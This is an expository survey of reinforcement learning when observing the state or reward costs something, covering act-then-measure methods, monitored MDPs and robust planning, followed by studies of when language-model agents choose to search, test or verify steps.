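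Recurrent networks, which carry information forward from earlier steps, don't have this limitation. An agent with one balanced the pole with only a few measurements per episode at a cost of 0.3. But its results varied a lot between training runs, which hurt its average performance on harder tasks.

In 2023, Bellinger and colleagues proposed DMSOA, in which the agent chooses a control action and how many times to repeat it before looking again. It learned to look after every third step in pole balancing, so it made about 70 decisions in a 200-step episode. It also won more games of Pong than the stale-flag agent, with fewer measurements. Both agents looked less often while the ball was moving away from their paddle.

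On a moon-landing task, the bonus that these experiments gave for each unmeasured step distorted the scores. DMSOA landed more often and faster, but the other agent scored slightly higher because it stayed in the air longer and collected more bonuses.

### Paying to see rewards

In a related problem, the agent always sees the state but has to pay to see its reward. This happens when a person has to judge each result, or when the outcome of a treatment shows up only in an expensive test. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020; first presented at a workshop in 2016) studies this problem mainly in bandit problems, where the agent chooses repeatedly among a few options, called arms, whose average rewards it doesn't know.

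The best strategy is to observe for a while and then stop for good. If the agent doesn't observe at some step, it knows just as much at the next one and has less time left to use new information. So if observing isn't worthwhile now, it won't become worthwhile later. But if the state is hidden and keeps changing, the agent may never be able to stop.

When an agent must pay to observe rewards, its loss grows faster with the number of steps n. Suppose two arms differ by Δ in average reward. Telling them apart takes about 1/Δ² observations, and choosing the worse arm for all n steps loses nΔ. In an ordinary bandit problem, the agent loses only Δ each time it observes the worse arm, so it loses about 1/Δ while learning which arm is better. Its loss is largest when it would lose the same amount whether or not it learned, which happens at Δ = n^(−1/2) and gives a loss of about n^(1/2). If every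 observation has a fixed price c, learning costs about c/Δ² instead. The loss is then largest at Δ = (c/n)^(1/3), and it grows as n^(2/3). Over a million steps, ignoring constants, the loss is about 10,000 instead of 1,000.

Standard exploration methods don't help the agent decide when to pay. Optimistic methods try an arm because it might be the best, but paying to see an arm's reward is never better in itself than choosing the same arm without paying. The one-step rule stops observing too soon here as well, because one more observation seldom changes which arm looks best.

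Krueger and colleagues instead estimate how many observations in a row the agent would need before it preferred a different action. The agent observes only if their total price is less than some multiple of the loss it expects from committing to the action it prefers now. For example, if it would need 50 observations at a price of 2 each, and the multiple is 1, it observes only if it expects to lose more than 100 by committing now. In simulations over 10,000 steps, this rule never quite beat the best alternative at any one price, but its performance suffered less than the others' when the price changed.

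When actions also change the state, some rewards are not worth paying anything to see. Every chess game begins from the same position, so learning the reward for being there can't affect any choice. The agent may also benefit from first exploring how its actions change the state, which is free, and then paying to see rewards only where they could change its route. In *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Schulze and Evans (2018) estimated the long-term benefit of paying by searching through simulated futures.

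In a monitored MDP, whether the agent sees the reward depends on a second process, the monitor, which the agent may be able to influence. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) describes a corridor with a button that turns on monitoring, which penalizes the agent for as long as it stays on. The best policy is to walk to the far end without pressing the button, since the agent earns the reward there whether or not it sees it. But to learn this, the agent must first press the button, even though doing so otherwise only lowers its total reward.

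Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, also allow for rewards that the agent can never see, for example because no supervisor works in the evening. An optimistic agent would keep trying to see them forever. Their agent assumes the worst about any reward it has not yet seen. That assumption alone would stop it from looking for rewards that are merely hard to see, so it reserves some episodes only for seeing new rewards. The number of these episodes grows with the logarithm of the total number of episodes, and in the rest the agent tries to earn as much reward as it can. It therefore separates exploring from exploiting by episode instead of by measurement.

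The method beat the previous best algorithm on 43 of 48 small test problems and matched it on the other five. It found the best cautious policy even when the monitor, while switched on, revealed the reward on only 5 percent of steps. It needed about 30 percent fewer steps when it knew in advance how the monitor worked. The drawback of its caution is that the agent will avoid the best option if it can never observe that option's reward.

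Kazemipour and colleagues also proved the first limit on how long learning takes in such problems. The limit is proportional to the number of states, rather than its fifth power, and inversely proportional to the smallest chance of seeing a visible reward. It is still not a practical guide, because it contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)⁵, which is 10 billion when the discount factor γ is 0.99, as in their tests.

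### Larger problems since 2025

Recent work has moved towards farming and health care, where the state has many parts and data are scarce. In *To Measure or Not* (2025), an agent that manages crops can choose which features of the field to measure, whereas most earlier methods let the agent observe only everything or nothing. With ten features, the agent has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations to choose from at every step, so doubling the table of actions is no longer enough.

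*From POMDP Theory to Deep RL with Particle Filters* gives a guarantee for a complete learning agent that can handle continuous states. The algorithm, PF-MCTQ, refits its model at intervals that double in length, so a million steps need only about 20 refits. It tracks the belief with particles and searches a few steps ahead, then uses QMDP values beyond that. The proof divides the agent's total loss into parts due to the model, the particles, the random simulations and QMDP's overestimates. Each extra step of search reduces the loss from QMDP but increases the error from the simulations, so the guarantee is best at a moderate depth. The proof assumes that simple random exploration is enough to learn the model, so it doesn't show when an exploratory look is worthwhile.

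Rawashdeh (2025), in *Optimizing Algorithms for Mobile Health Interventions with Active Querying Optimization*, tried to make act-then-measure learn better from little data. ATMQ stores a single number for each value in its table. Rawashdeh's Bayesian version stores a mean μ and a variance σ², and updates them with a rule borrowed from the Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a quantity through noise:

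K = σ² / (σ² + τ²)

μ ← μ + K × (target − μ)

σ² ← (1 − K) σ²

Here τ² is the assumed noise in each target. Each experience greatly changes values the agent is unsure of and barely changes well-established ones.

On the four-by-four semi-slippery lake, the Bayesian version scored 0.64 and Rawashdeh's standard version scored 0.53, both using about six measurements per episode. The Bayesian version also settled sooner and varied less between runs. But Krale and colleagues had reported 0.75 for ATMQ on the same kind of lake at the same measurement cost, with fewer than half as many measurements. The difference between the two implementations of standard ATMQ was therefore larger than the Bayesian version's improvement.

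On the fully slippery lake, the Bayesian agent made 84 measurements per episode and scored −3.64, while the standard one made 4 and scored −0.17. Without the measurement penalties, they would have scored 0.55 and 0.04. The Bayesian agent therefore reached the goal in more than half of its episodes, which hardly any agent in the earlier tests did, but its measurements took about 4.2 off its score per episode, while reaching the goal added only 1.

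Rawashdeh attributes the excess to variances that stay high when outcomes are random. The update rule doesn't support this explanation well. It shrinks the variance with every update, however noisy the outcomes are, and the measuring value depends on the means, not the variances. High variances could persist in large environments where the agent seldom returns to the same state, but the lake has only 16 squares.

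Rawashdeh then tested both versions in ADAPTS, a simulator based on HeartSteps V2, a clinical trial of phone messages that encourage people to exercise. Five times a day, the agent decides whether to send a suggestion and whether to send a survey about the user's attitude to physical activity. Over 500 simulated days, both versions earned slightly positive rewards but showed no lasting improvement. The standard version gradually cut its surveys to just under 40 percent of decision points, while the Bayesian one kept sending them at more than 80 percent.

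The simulator breaks several of the method's assumptions. Rawashdeh had to reduce continuous quantities to 64 states, which loses detail and leaves few visits to each state. The survey reveals only part of what drives the user's behaviour, so the agent is still uncertain after a look. Surveys also make users less engaged later on, an effect that a fixed penalty per look leaves out. Gao and colleagues designed their learner for this last problem, and it estimates the unknown properties of the environment and the user's hidden state together.

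## What if looking disturbs the world, fails or rests on a wrong model?

In an ACNO-MDP, each look subtracts a fixed amount from the agent's reward, always works and changes nothing in the world. In practice, a survey can annoy the person who answers it, and a sensor can fail to return a reading. The agent's estimate of how fast the world changes between looks can also be wrong. Each of these problems affects when the agent should look.

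### When looking does harm

Gao and colleagues study exercise apps like the one in the previous section. Surveys show how committed the user is to being active, but they also make the user less engaged, so later suggestions have less effect. They model this as an actively observable MDP, or AOMDP, which has nine parts. In the notation used so far, these are

(Z, U, O, A, M, P, E, r, γ)

Z is the part of the state the agent always sees, such as the user's engagement, and U is the hidden part, here the user's commitment. O contains noisy signals about the hidden part that the agent gets without measuring, such as how often the user exercises unprompted, and E gives their probabilities. A, M and γ mean the same as in an ACNO-MDP, and r is a known function of the next state. The transition probabilities P depend on both the control action and the measurement, and measuring carries no separate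 penalty.

Each step goes as follows:

1. The agent sees z and a free signal o.
2. It decides whether to measure. If it does, it sees the hidden state u exactly.
3. It chooses a control action a.
4. The world moves to a new state with probability P(z′, u′ | z, u, m, a). The reward depends on this state, so the agent may not see it.

Let V₁(u) be the value of knowing u after measuring, and V₀(u) the value of knowing u if nobody had sent a survey. V₀(b) is the value of acting on the belief b without a survey. Apart from discounting, the advantage of measuring is then

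[ E V₀(u) − V₀(b) ] + E[ V₁(u) − V₀(u) ]

where the averages are over the hidden states in the agent's belief. The left-hand bracket is the ordinary value of information, which can't be negative. The right-hand term is the lasting effect of the survey, which can be. Measuring raises the value of the best policy if the gain outweighs the harm in some situation the agent will face. Merely having the option can't lower that value, because the agent can leave it unused.

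For example, suppose a user is receptive on 60 percent of days, and a suggestion earns 1 on those days and loses 1 on the others. An agent that never surveys the user should always send the suggestion, which earns 0.2 per day on average. Surveying first and sending the suggestion only when the user is receptive raises the average to 0.6, but each survey has a 20 percent chance of making the user delete the app that evening. A survey therefore gains 0.4 today and loses, on average, a fifth of the value of the remaining days. Without discounting, the agent should send surveys only in the last five days of the programme. With five days left, the four days after today are worth 1.77, so the expected harm is 0.35. With six days left, the expected harm is just over 0.40. No fixed penalty per survey gives this policy, because the harm depends on the value of the remaining days.

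A real agent has to learn how large the harm is. Gao and colleagues' agent represents its belief with 50 particles, each a possible history of the user's commitment. Each day, the agent draws a new guess at the unknown properties of the environment for each particle, consistent with that particle's history. It then reweights the particles by how well they explain what it sees. After a survey, it sets all the particles to the true value.

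The agent chooses its actions by randomised least-squares value iteration. It fits a linear regression that predicts long-run reward from its belief, the user's engagement and the action. It then draws the regression weights at random from those the data make plausible and takes the action with the highest prediction. The draws vary widely while data are scarce, so the agent tries both asking and not asking. It learns how much harm surveys do from what happens after them, so nobody has to specify the size of that harm.

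Gao and colleagues also prove that the experience needed to learn a near-optimal policy grows only polynomially with the size of a finite AOMDP, whereas in a general POMDP it can grow exponentially with the number of steps. But the proof assumes that the reward depends only on the visible part of the state. In the exercise app, the reward is the hidden commitment, so the theorem doesn't cover their experiments.

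They tested the agent on 42 simulated users, each based on a participant in the HeartSteps trial, and repeated every test 50 times. They varied how much the user's commitment affects the benefit of a suggestion, and how much a survey harms later commitment. The table gives both as effect sizes, in standard deviations of the random variation in commitment, and shows which strategy earned the most.

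| Effect of commitment on the benefit | No harm | Harm of 0.010 | Harm of 0.039 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.026 | always ask | never ask | never ask |
| 0.119 | always ask | learn when to ask | never ask |
| 0.191 | always ask | learn when to ask | never ask |

(One passage in the paper swaps the names of the two levels of harm. The table follows the layout of the plots.)

The agent that learned when to ask came a close second when surveys did no harm. At the highest level of harm, it fell behind early but later gained reward faster than the agent that never asked, so the ranking at that level may depend on how long the programme lasts. The agent that never asked earned much less when the free signals carried no information about commitment.

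The learning agent asked less often as the harm grew and more often as the benefit grew. It still estimated how commitment changes almost as accurately as an agent that always asked, so a few surveys were enough to learn the model. In a separate test, giving the agent too simple a model of the user hardly changed its reward. The simpler model had fewer quantities to estimate from little data, and the agent learned the values of its actions from experience instead of calculating them from the model.

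The original trial didn't include these surveys, so Gao and colleagues set the level of harm by hand. The experiment shows which strategy suits each level, but not how harmful real surveys are.

Dyna-ATMQ, the learner based on act-then-measure, generally did worse in these tests, even though the researchers tried four penalties for a survey and reported the best result. *From POMDP Theory to Deep RL with Particle Filters* later ran Dyna-ATMQ on the same twelve scenarios, where it asked on about half of the days. When surveys did delayed harm, it often lost to an agent that never asked. It did relatively better when suggestions had a larger effect or the free signals were uninformative. The agent that never asked came first in most scenarios, but it had a model tailored to the simulator, and the comparison left out both the agent that always asks and the one that learns when to ask.

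### When a look may fail

Some agents can't look whenever they choose. A wireless sensor may lose its connection, and a customer may not answer a letter. In the model from *Reinforcement Learning with Action-Triggered Observations*, each action a reveals the new state with a known or learnable probability β(a), and otherwise reveals nothing. When the agent does see the state, it also learns the total reward it has earned since the last time. The value of an action is

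Q(b, a) = R(b, a) + γ β(a) Σ_s′ b′(s′) V(s′) + γ (1 − β(a)) V(b′)

With probability β(a), the agent continues from a known state, and otherwise from the predicted belief b′.

This becomes an ACNO-MDP if every control action has two versions, one with β = 0 and the usual reward, and one with β = 1 and a reward lower by the observation cost c. Setting β to 0 or 1 removes one of the last two terms, which leaves the Bellman equation for acting without or with a measurement, respectively.

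If the agent pays c for an attempt that works with probability β, the net value of the attempt is

β γ [ Σ_s′ b′(s′) V(s′) − V(b′) ] − c

so the information has to be worth more when attempts often fail. Take the machine with a 10 percent breakdown rate, and suppose that an inspection costs 2 but gives a result only half the time. The agent should now wait 12 steps instead of 8 before its first attempt, then try again after every step until one works. It earns 0.264 per step, compared with 0.462 if inspections never fail. A reliable inspection costing 4 would give almost the same result, 0.266. The small difference comes from the delay after a failure. If the agent could retry immediately, failing half the time would be equivalent to doubling the price.

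The model assumes that the chance of seeing the state depends only on the action. This would often be wrong for the parcel agent, because silence can be evidence that a customer has moved. If 80 percent of customers still at their old address answer within a day but only 30 percent of those who have moved do, a day without an answer raises the probability of a move from 0.20 to 0.14 / 0.30, or about 0.47. Even though the check failed, the agent should then decline the order if it can't wait or ask again.

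As in an ACNO-MDP, the agent can plan everything up to its next observation as soon as it has seen the state, although it no longer knows when that observation will come. The learning algorithm in *Reinforcement Learning with Action-Triggered Observations* therefore chooses whole sequences of actions. After K episodes, its total loss compared with the best policy is at most of the order of

√( K d³ / (1 − γ)³ )

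ignoring logarithms, where d is the number of features that describe the states and actions. The average loss per episode thus halves when the number of episodes quadruples. Algorithms of this type have the same guarantee when they see every state. This doesn't mean that missing observations are harmless, since the comparison is with the best policy that has the same chances of seeing the state.

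The guarantee also assumes that the agent can find the best of infinitely many action sequences and already has an accurate description of how actions change the features. Learning that description takes on the order of K²d⁴/(1 − γ)⁴ exploratory samples, which the loss doesn't include. For a large K, this preparation could take far longer than the K episodes.

The experiments gave the agent the exact description and 1,012 candidate sequences. In one task, the agent had to keep swimming upstream to reach a large reward. It learned fastest when it saw the state after only 5 percent of its actions, because it stuck to each plan for longer and explored further. In another, it had to stay near the middle of the river, and it earned more when it saw the state more often and could correct its course. Within each test, every action had the same chance of revealing the state, so the results show the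 effect of observing more or less often, but not whether the agent can choose well between acting and looking.

### When the model is wrong

Suppose a reliable inspection costs 2, and the agent believes the machine breaks down at a rate of 2 percent per step when the true rate is 10 percent. The agent then inspects every 16 steps instead of every 8, and earns 0.384 per step instead of 0.462, a loss of 0.078. It would lose less, 0.055 per step, if it believed the rate was 10 percent when the true rate was 2 percent.

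The agent can discover the error from its inspections. If the rate were 2 percent, it would find the machine broken at 28 percent of inspections, but the actual figure is 81 percent. Finding the machine broken three times in a row is about 26 times as likely at the higher rate as at 2 percent. However, three inspections take 48 steps, so an agent that inspects too rarely is also slow to discover its mistake.

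Robust planning guards against errors in the model in advance. In *Robust Active Measuring under Model Uncertainty*, Krale and colleagues replace each transition probability with an interval. The agent looks for the policy with the highest return against an opponent, called nature, that chooses the probabilities within these intervals that are worst for the agent. Nature can choose differently at every step.

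If the agent knows only that the breakdown rate is between 2 and 10 percent, it plans for 10 percent and inspects every 8 steps. If the range instead goes up to 60 percent, a working machine may earn only 1.67 on average before it breaks down, which is less than the price of an inspection. The agent plans for that worst case and never inspects, so in the long run it earns nothing, even if the true rate is 2 percent.

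Krale and colleagues show the same effect in a problem where the agent ends up in an unlucky state with probability p and a lucky one otherwise. A risky action earns 1 in the lucky state and loses 1 in the unlucky one, a safe action earns 0, and a measurement costs 0.2. The agent has three sensible plans:

risky action without measuring: 1 − 2p

safe action without measuring: 0

measure, then take the risk only if lucky: 0.8 − p

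Measuring is best when p is between 0.2 and 0.8. If p could be as high as 0.9, the cautious agent assumes p is 0.9 and plays safe without measuring. If p is really 0.5, the agent misses an expected return of 0.3.

Caution can also make an agent measure too much, because the worst case depends on whether it measures. In another of their examples, one action earns 0.8 in state A, a different one earns 1 in state B, and the wrong action earns nothing. The probability p of state A can take any value, and the cautious agent compares the worst case with measuring to the worst case without. If it measures, the worst case is p = 1, which earns 0.8 before the cost. If it doesn't, the worst case is p = 0.56, where both actions earn only 0.44 on average. The agent will therefore pay up to 0.36 to measure. But if p is really 0.95, always choosing the action for state A earns 0.76 and measuring raises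 this to 0.81, so the information is worth only 0.05.

A planner that uses a single pessimistic model makes a different mistake in this example. In that model p = 1, so measuring would reveal nothing and the planner never measures. The robust version of act-then-measure avoids this by calculating a separate worst case for not measuring, which takes most of its running time.

Krale and colleagues propose measurement leniency to keep caution from discouraging useful measurements. The agent still chooses its control actions for the worst case, but it may also measure when doing so is worthwhile under a less pessimistic model. In the lucky-or-unlucky problem with p at most 0.9, a lenient agent that assumes p = 0.5 when deciding whether to measure would measure, losing 0.1 if p is really 0.9 and gaining 0.3 if p is 0.5. In general, leniency can lower the worst-case return by at most c/(1 − γ),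 the cost of measuring at every step.

They tested these planners in a winding maze with a measurement cost of 0.01. A safe move covers one or two squares with equal probability, while a risky one covers three squares with probability 0.6 and otherwise none. The risky move is faster on average, covering 1.8 squares against 1.5. The researchers let any outcome be up to 1/α times its stated probability, so a lower α means more uncertainty. In the worst case, the safe move is faster when α is below 0.7.

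When the planners knew the correct α, the one that relied on average probabilities did worst. In another test, all of them planned for α = 0.6 while the true value varied. When the true α was above 0.7, the planners that judged measurements by an average or optimistic model beat the more cautious ones, because they measured more and could take advantage of the better conditions. They did slightly worse than the cautious planners when uncertainty was high.

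In the simulated drone task, leniency made no significant difference. The robust planners reached the goal more often than the planner with a single pessimistic model, but they also measured more. Once the penalty for measuring was subtracted, they scored slightly lower when the uncertainty matched what they had planned for and about the same when it didn't. The maze and drone tests used the worst case for an agent that sees every state, because the true worst case was too hard to compute. The tests therefore left out the situation the robust method handles best, in which the worst-case environment makes the state harder to guess when the agent doesn't look.

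*Pessimistic Iterative Planning with RNNs for Robust POMDPs* (2024) also uses probability intervals and minimises the worst-case expected cost in more general POMDPs. If nature can change the probabilities at every step, however, the agent can't use past breakdowns to predict future ones, so looking can't improve its model. In *Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2025), Bovy, Suilen and colleagues instead consider a finite set of complete models, such as those of experts who disagree, and look for the policy with the highest worst-case return across them. If one of the models holds throughout, an agent that isn't sure whether its machine's breakdown probability is 2 or 10 percent can use its inspections to find out.

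## Do language-model agents check facts at the right times?

A language-model agent can usually run a search before answering a question, look inside a data file before loading it, or try a test before submitting a bug fix. It faces the same choice as the parcel agent. The unknown state might be the file's format, and the possible loss might be a wrong answer or a damaged file. The agent can also ask its user, which the next section covers.

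The parcel example used assumed values for every probability, cost and loss. Somebody has to estimate these values for a real agent, and some are much harder to estimate than others.

### Where the numbers come from

The probability that the agent is right without checking can come from records of similar cases or from a confidence estimate the model generates for its answer. That estimate is useful for this only if it is calibrated, meaning that answers given 70 percent confidence are right about 70 percent of the time.

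A check's reliability is fairly easy to measure. *Risk-Controlled Selective LLM Answering by Pricing Label-Free Checks* (2026) describes each check by how often it agrees with right answers, how often it agrees with wrong ones, and how much computation it uses. Suppose a check agrees with 90 percent of right answers and 30 percent of wrong ones. By Bayes' rule, an agent that was 50 percent sure of its answer becomes 75 percent sure if the check agrees and 12.5 percent sure if it doesn't. The paper compares seven checks, and their ranking by computation depends on whether the text they generate is weighted by the size of the model that generates it.

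The agent's users still have to estimate how bad a mistake would be, because they can't learn that by studying the model.

The hardest thing to estimate from data is how much a particular check will help. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) distinguishes a model's need for a tool, which depends on how well it would do without the tool, from the tool's utility, which is how much the tool would improve the result. A model may need a search but gain nothing from it because the search finds nothing useful. Simple estimators based on a model's internal activations could predict need but couldn't reliably predict utility. The value of information is the difference between the expected results with and without the tool, and need depends only on the result without it.

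### Calibrate-Then-Act

*Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) tested whether a model makes better decisions about checking when given explicit probabilities. The tests used Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on three tasks.

The first is a game in which one of three boxes holds a prize worth 1. At each turn the agent can look in a box, which multiplies its eventual reward by a discount factor γ, or commit to a box and end the game. Suppose the probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and γ is 0.8. Guessing at once earns 0.6. If the agent looks in the most probable box first, it finds the prize with probability 0.6 and earns 0.8. Otherwise the probabilities of the other two boxes become 0.75 and 0.25. Guessing then would earn 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, while a second look settles the matter and earns 0.8² = 0.64. The total for checking is

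0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.64 = 0.736

Ding and colleagues give the best rule as committing once the top probability exceeds γ, and otherwise looking in the most probable box. Committing above γ must be right, because an agent that looks can't earn more than γ. Looking when the top probability is lower is right for two boxes but can be wrong for three. If all three are equally likely and γ is 0.4, an agent following the rule looks, since 1/3 is less than 0.4. Looking once and then guessing earns 0.4 × 2/3 = 0.27 on average, while guessing at once earns 0.33. The scores below measure how often the model followed this rule, so they only approximate how well it played.

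| Qwen3-8B in 100 games | Followed the rule | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| No probabilities, no reasoning | 11% | 0.441 |
| No probabilities, with reasoning | 23% | 0.476 |
| Probabilities, no reasoning | 20% | 0.436 |
| Probabilities, with reasoning | 94% | 0.625 |

The rule itself earned 0.649. Each game had its own random probabilities, so a player who didn't know them could follow the rule only by luck. The rise from 23 to 94 percent is therefore weaker evidence of improved judgement than it seems. The rise from 20 to 94 percent is more informative about reasoning, because the model had the same probabilities in both cases and used them properly only when it could write out its reasoning first.

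In the second task, the model answers factual questions about obscure subjects and can run one search before answering. Searching multiplies the reward for a correct answer by γ, a number drawn at random between 0.1 and 0.65. The model should search if γ times its chance of being right after a search is higher than its chance of being right from memory. Answers after a search were right 58 percent of the time, so the model should search when its chance of being right from memory is below 29 percent if γ is 0.5, or below 12 percent if γ is 0.2.

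| Strategy | Questions searched | Correct | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 0% | 22.6% | 0.226 |
| Always search | 100% | 57.8% | 0.213 |
| Model decides, no reasoning | 97.7% | 61.9% | 0.244 |
| Model decides, with reasoning | 61.4% | 50.1% | 0.283 |
| Same, with calibrated confidence | 65.3% | 51.2% | 0.293 |

The model's stated confidence was a very poor guide to whether it was right. Its expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate, was 0.618. Since the model knew only 22.6 percent of the answers, almost all of that gap must be overconfidence. Ding and colleagues used questions with known answers to map each stated confidence to its actual success rate, which cut the error to 0.029.

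Calibration alone isn't enough for an agent to decide which questions to look up. A model that gave every question a probability of 0.226 would be perfectly calibrated. It could still respond to γ by searching only when γ is above 0.39, which would earn about 0.26. The reasoning model beat that even without corrected confidence, so its original confidence already gave some indication of which questions it could answer. The correction added only 0.010, which could easily be chance with 1,000 questions. The method also gives the model a single search success rate for all questions, so it leaves out how utility differs between them. *To Call or Not to Call* found utility the hardest quantity to predict.

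The third task is to write code that reads a data file and answers a question about it. The agent doesn't know which character separates the columns, which quotation mark the file uses or how many lines to skip at the top. It can test for one of these features at a time, or guess them and run its code. Each test and each run multiplies the reward by a discount factor. File names contain hints, and a small predictor trained on earlier files guesses each feature correctly 67 percent of the time, so it gets all three right about 30 percent of the time.

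Whether to test or guess first depends on the prices. Suppose each test multiplies the reward by 0.75 and a failed run reveals nothing. If a run has the same discount, testing everything first earns 0.75⁴ = 0.32. Guessing first and testing only after a failure earns

0.3 × 0.75 + 0.7 × 0.75 × 0.32 = 0.39

If a run costs as much as four tests, testing first earns 0.133 and guessing first 0.124.

Ding and colleagues trained the model on this task by reinforcement learning to maximize the discounted reward. Its reward rose from 0.229 to 0.259, but it always tested before its first run, however much each test or run reduced the reward. An agent that also received the predictor's probabilities during training earned 0.268 and sometimes guessed first when runs reduced the reward only slightly. It did significantly better than the other agent when a run reduced the reward no more than a test did.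 When a run reduced the reward more than a test, the two agents did not differ significantly, as one would expect if testing first is usually right under those conditions.

The agent's reward depended heavily on the quality of the probabilities. It earned 0.259 without a predictor, 0.251 with one that was right 52 percent of the time, and 0.203 with one that was confidently wrong. These figures suggest that an agent is better off with no estimate than with a mediocre one, although Ding and colleagues describe their method as robust to imperfect estimates. Even with good estimates, the gain was only about 3.5 percent in both the question and file tasks, and the experiments cover a single small model.

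### Which steps to check in a long task

An agent that fixes software may take 50 steps before it submits anything, so it has to decide which of them to check. Suppose each step goes wrong with probability 0.01, a check costs as much as one step, and an agent that finds an error has to redo everything since its last check. Checking every k steps then costs, per finished step,

(k + 1) / (k × 0.99ᵏ)

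This is lowest, at about 1.22, when the agent checks every 9 or 10 steps, compared with 2.02 when it checks after every step. If a check costs four times as much, the best interval is 18 steps, so the agent should check about half as often, as with the machine inspections. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) derives a formula for the best interval when an agent has to go back in this way. The paper's forecasts for GPT-6 Astra identified the best interval at every checking cost tested.

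Checking at fixed intervals makes sense if every step is equally risky, but in coding, a mistake just before submission may matter more than an unnecessary look at a file. In *SWE-VERIFIER*, Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026) tried several schedules for checking on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. At each check, the agent, based on the model MiniMax-M2.7, proposes five actions instead of one, and the same model then acts as a verifier and picks the best. This gives the agent a second opinion on what to do, but no new facts about the code.

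| Steps checked | Share of steps | Problems solved | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.5% | 1.00 |
| Every fifth step | 21% | 75.0% | 1.39 |
| Closing steps only | 4% | 76.6% | 1.29 |
| All steps | 100% | 76.0% | 2.32 |

The difference between 76.6 and 75.0 percent is eight problems. Each schedule with checks ran only once, and the baseline is an average of three runs that varied by about 1.4 points. So the results don't show that checking the closing steps solves more problems than any other schedule, or than no checks at all. They do show that checking every step costs far more without an obvious benefit. The cost of checking the closing steps leaves out the separate model that recognised them.

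Zou and colleagues then trained a small verifier to choose which steps to check. It scores each proposed action, and the agent generates alternatives only if the score is low. With checks on 3.4 percent of steps, the share of problems solved rose from 75.47 to 77.20 percent. Cost rose by 9 percent, excluding the cost of running the verifier. With a second coding model, the share solved rose from 72.60 to 74.27 percent. The gains are similar in size to the variation between runs, but chance is a less likely explanation because both models improved. With an untrained verifier, the first model solved 76.93 percent, so training accounts for little of its gain.

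More checking sometimes lowered the success rate. On a subset of 202 problems, an agent using one version of the trained verifier solved 72.3 percent when it checked about one step in 200, but only 67.2 percent when it checked every step, slightly below the 68.5 percent it solved without a verifier. This is consistent with Good's theorem, because the theorem assumes an agent that can ignore a misleading result, and this agent always carries out the action its verifier prefers.

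### When a check costs almost nothing

A program can check some facts about an action without a language model. In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) built one that examines a shell command (a typed instruction to the computer) before the agent runs it. It checks whether the command is well formed, whether the tool it names exists, and whether that tool accepts the options given. A check typically takes 2.55 milliseconds. On 9,930 commands, the program caught 95.8 percent of the invalid ones and wrongly flagged 10 percent of the valid ones.

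At that speed, the time the check takes hardly matters, and whether it is worthwhile depends on how much harm false alarms do. Four-fifths of Althoubi's commands were invalid. If an agent got only one command in twenty wrong, the same check would stop about 48 bad commands and 95 good ones in every 1,000. All the false alarms came from the test for options, because help pages don't list every option clearly. The other two tests caught half of the invalid commands and never flagged a valid one. Althoubi therefore proposes blocking a command only if it fails one of those two tests, and only warning about suspicious options. Ignoring one ambiguous type of option reduced the false alarms to 7 percent without missing any more invalid commands.

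Checking before acting is less useful when a mistake would be obvious at once. An invalid command often produces an error message, so the agent learns of the mistake without a separate check and can try again. But edits to files can fail silently. If somebody adds a line above lines 40 to 52 after an agent has read the file, an edit that replaces those lines by number will overwrite the wrong text without an error. In Althoubi's tests, shifts of this kind led to silent damage in 99.1 percent of cases. Edits that quoted the exact text to be replaced never caused silent damage, because they failed if the text wasn't there. The quotation acts as a check within the edit, so the agent doesn't need a separate one.

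These programs test whether a computer can carry out an action as written, not whether the action is a good idea. It may also be unclear which questions a program can settle. Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, gives the example of a firm that must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. A program can compare the dates, but somebody has to judge whether a conflict is material.

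Rhodes asked four models to sort conditions like these. On a set of rules for an AI agent, the models wrongly assigned to a program between 29 and 71 percent of the conditions that needed judgement. A newer reasoning model did so for 92 percent. The exact rates are uncertain because the set had only 24 such conditions and a language model had supplied the reference answers. But the error is dangerous because the program's check then approves actions that nobody has assessed.

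### Paying for tests that cannot change the decision

More recent models still run checks they don't need. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) gave seven models 324 scenarios in which an agent works with unreliable partners. In each scenario the model makes three decisions, such as whether to delegate a job, test a partner or do the work itself. The instructions include every probability and cost, so Chu and Huang could calculate the best choice exactly.

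GPT-5.6 Sol made all three decisions correctly in 96.9 percent of the scenarios, and the other models did so in 56.5 to 81.5 percent. In one group of 74 scenarios, the model first decides whether to test one of two partners and later has to deal with the possible replacement of one of them. Testing is worthwhile in 42 of these scenarios but not in the other 32. Gemini 3.8 Flash tested in 26 of those 32, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 29. Models also skipped worthwhile tests, but less often. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 8 of the 42.

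The seven models bought 108 unnecessary tests in total. In 61 of them, the result couldn't have improved any later decision. In other cases the information had some value, but less than its price. For example, six of the seven models bought a test that cost 0.30 and reduced the expected loss by 0.046.

The same models often missed information they could have gained through ordinary work. In one scenario, the agent can reserve the routes suggested by two advisers or rely on one adviser. Reserving both has a slightly lower expected cost at first (1.837 versus 1.860), but the agent then learns only whether at least one route worked. Relying on one adviser shows whether that adviser is any good, which lowers the expected cost over all three stages from 9.282 to 8.681. In 15 scenarios of this type, Sonnet chose the lower immediate cost 14 times and Haiku all 15 times, while Sol always chose the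 more informative action.

Seven of these scenarios have a counterpart in which the agent can buy similar information as an explicit audit. Sonnet bought the audit in all seven counterparts but ignored the information in all seven originals. It seems to respond more to whether an action looks like a check than to what the action would reveal. How often a model checks is therefore a poor measure of how well it values information.

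### Probabilities, costs or reasoning?

Ding and colleagues' results suggest that missing or wrong probabilities are a large part of the problem, at least for a small model. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) supports this view. It tested models on whether to accept contracts for tasks they might fail, and their decisions were roughly rational given their stated chances of success. If those estimates are wrong, a model that decides this way will choose badly even if its reasoning is sound.

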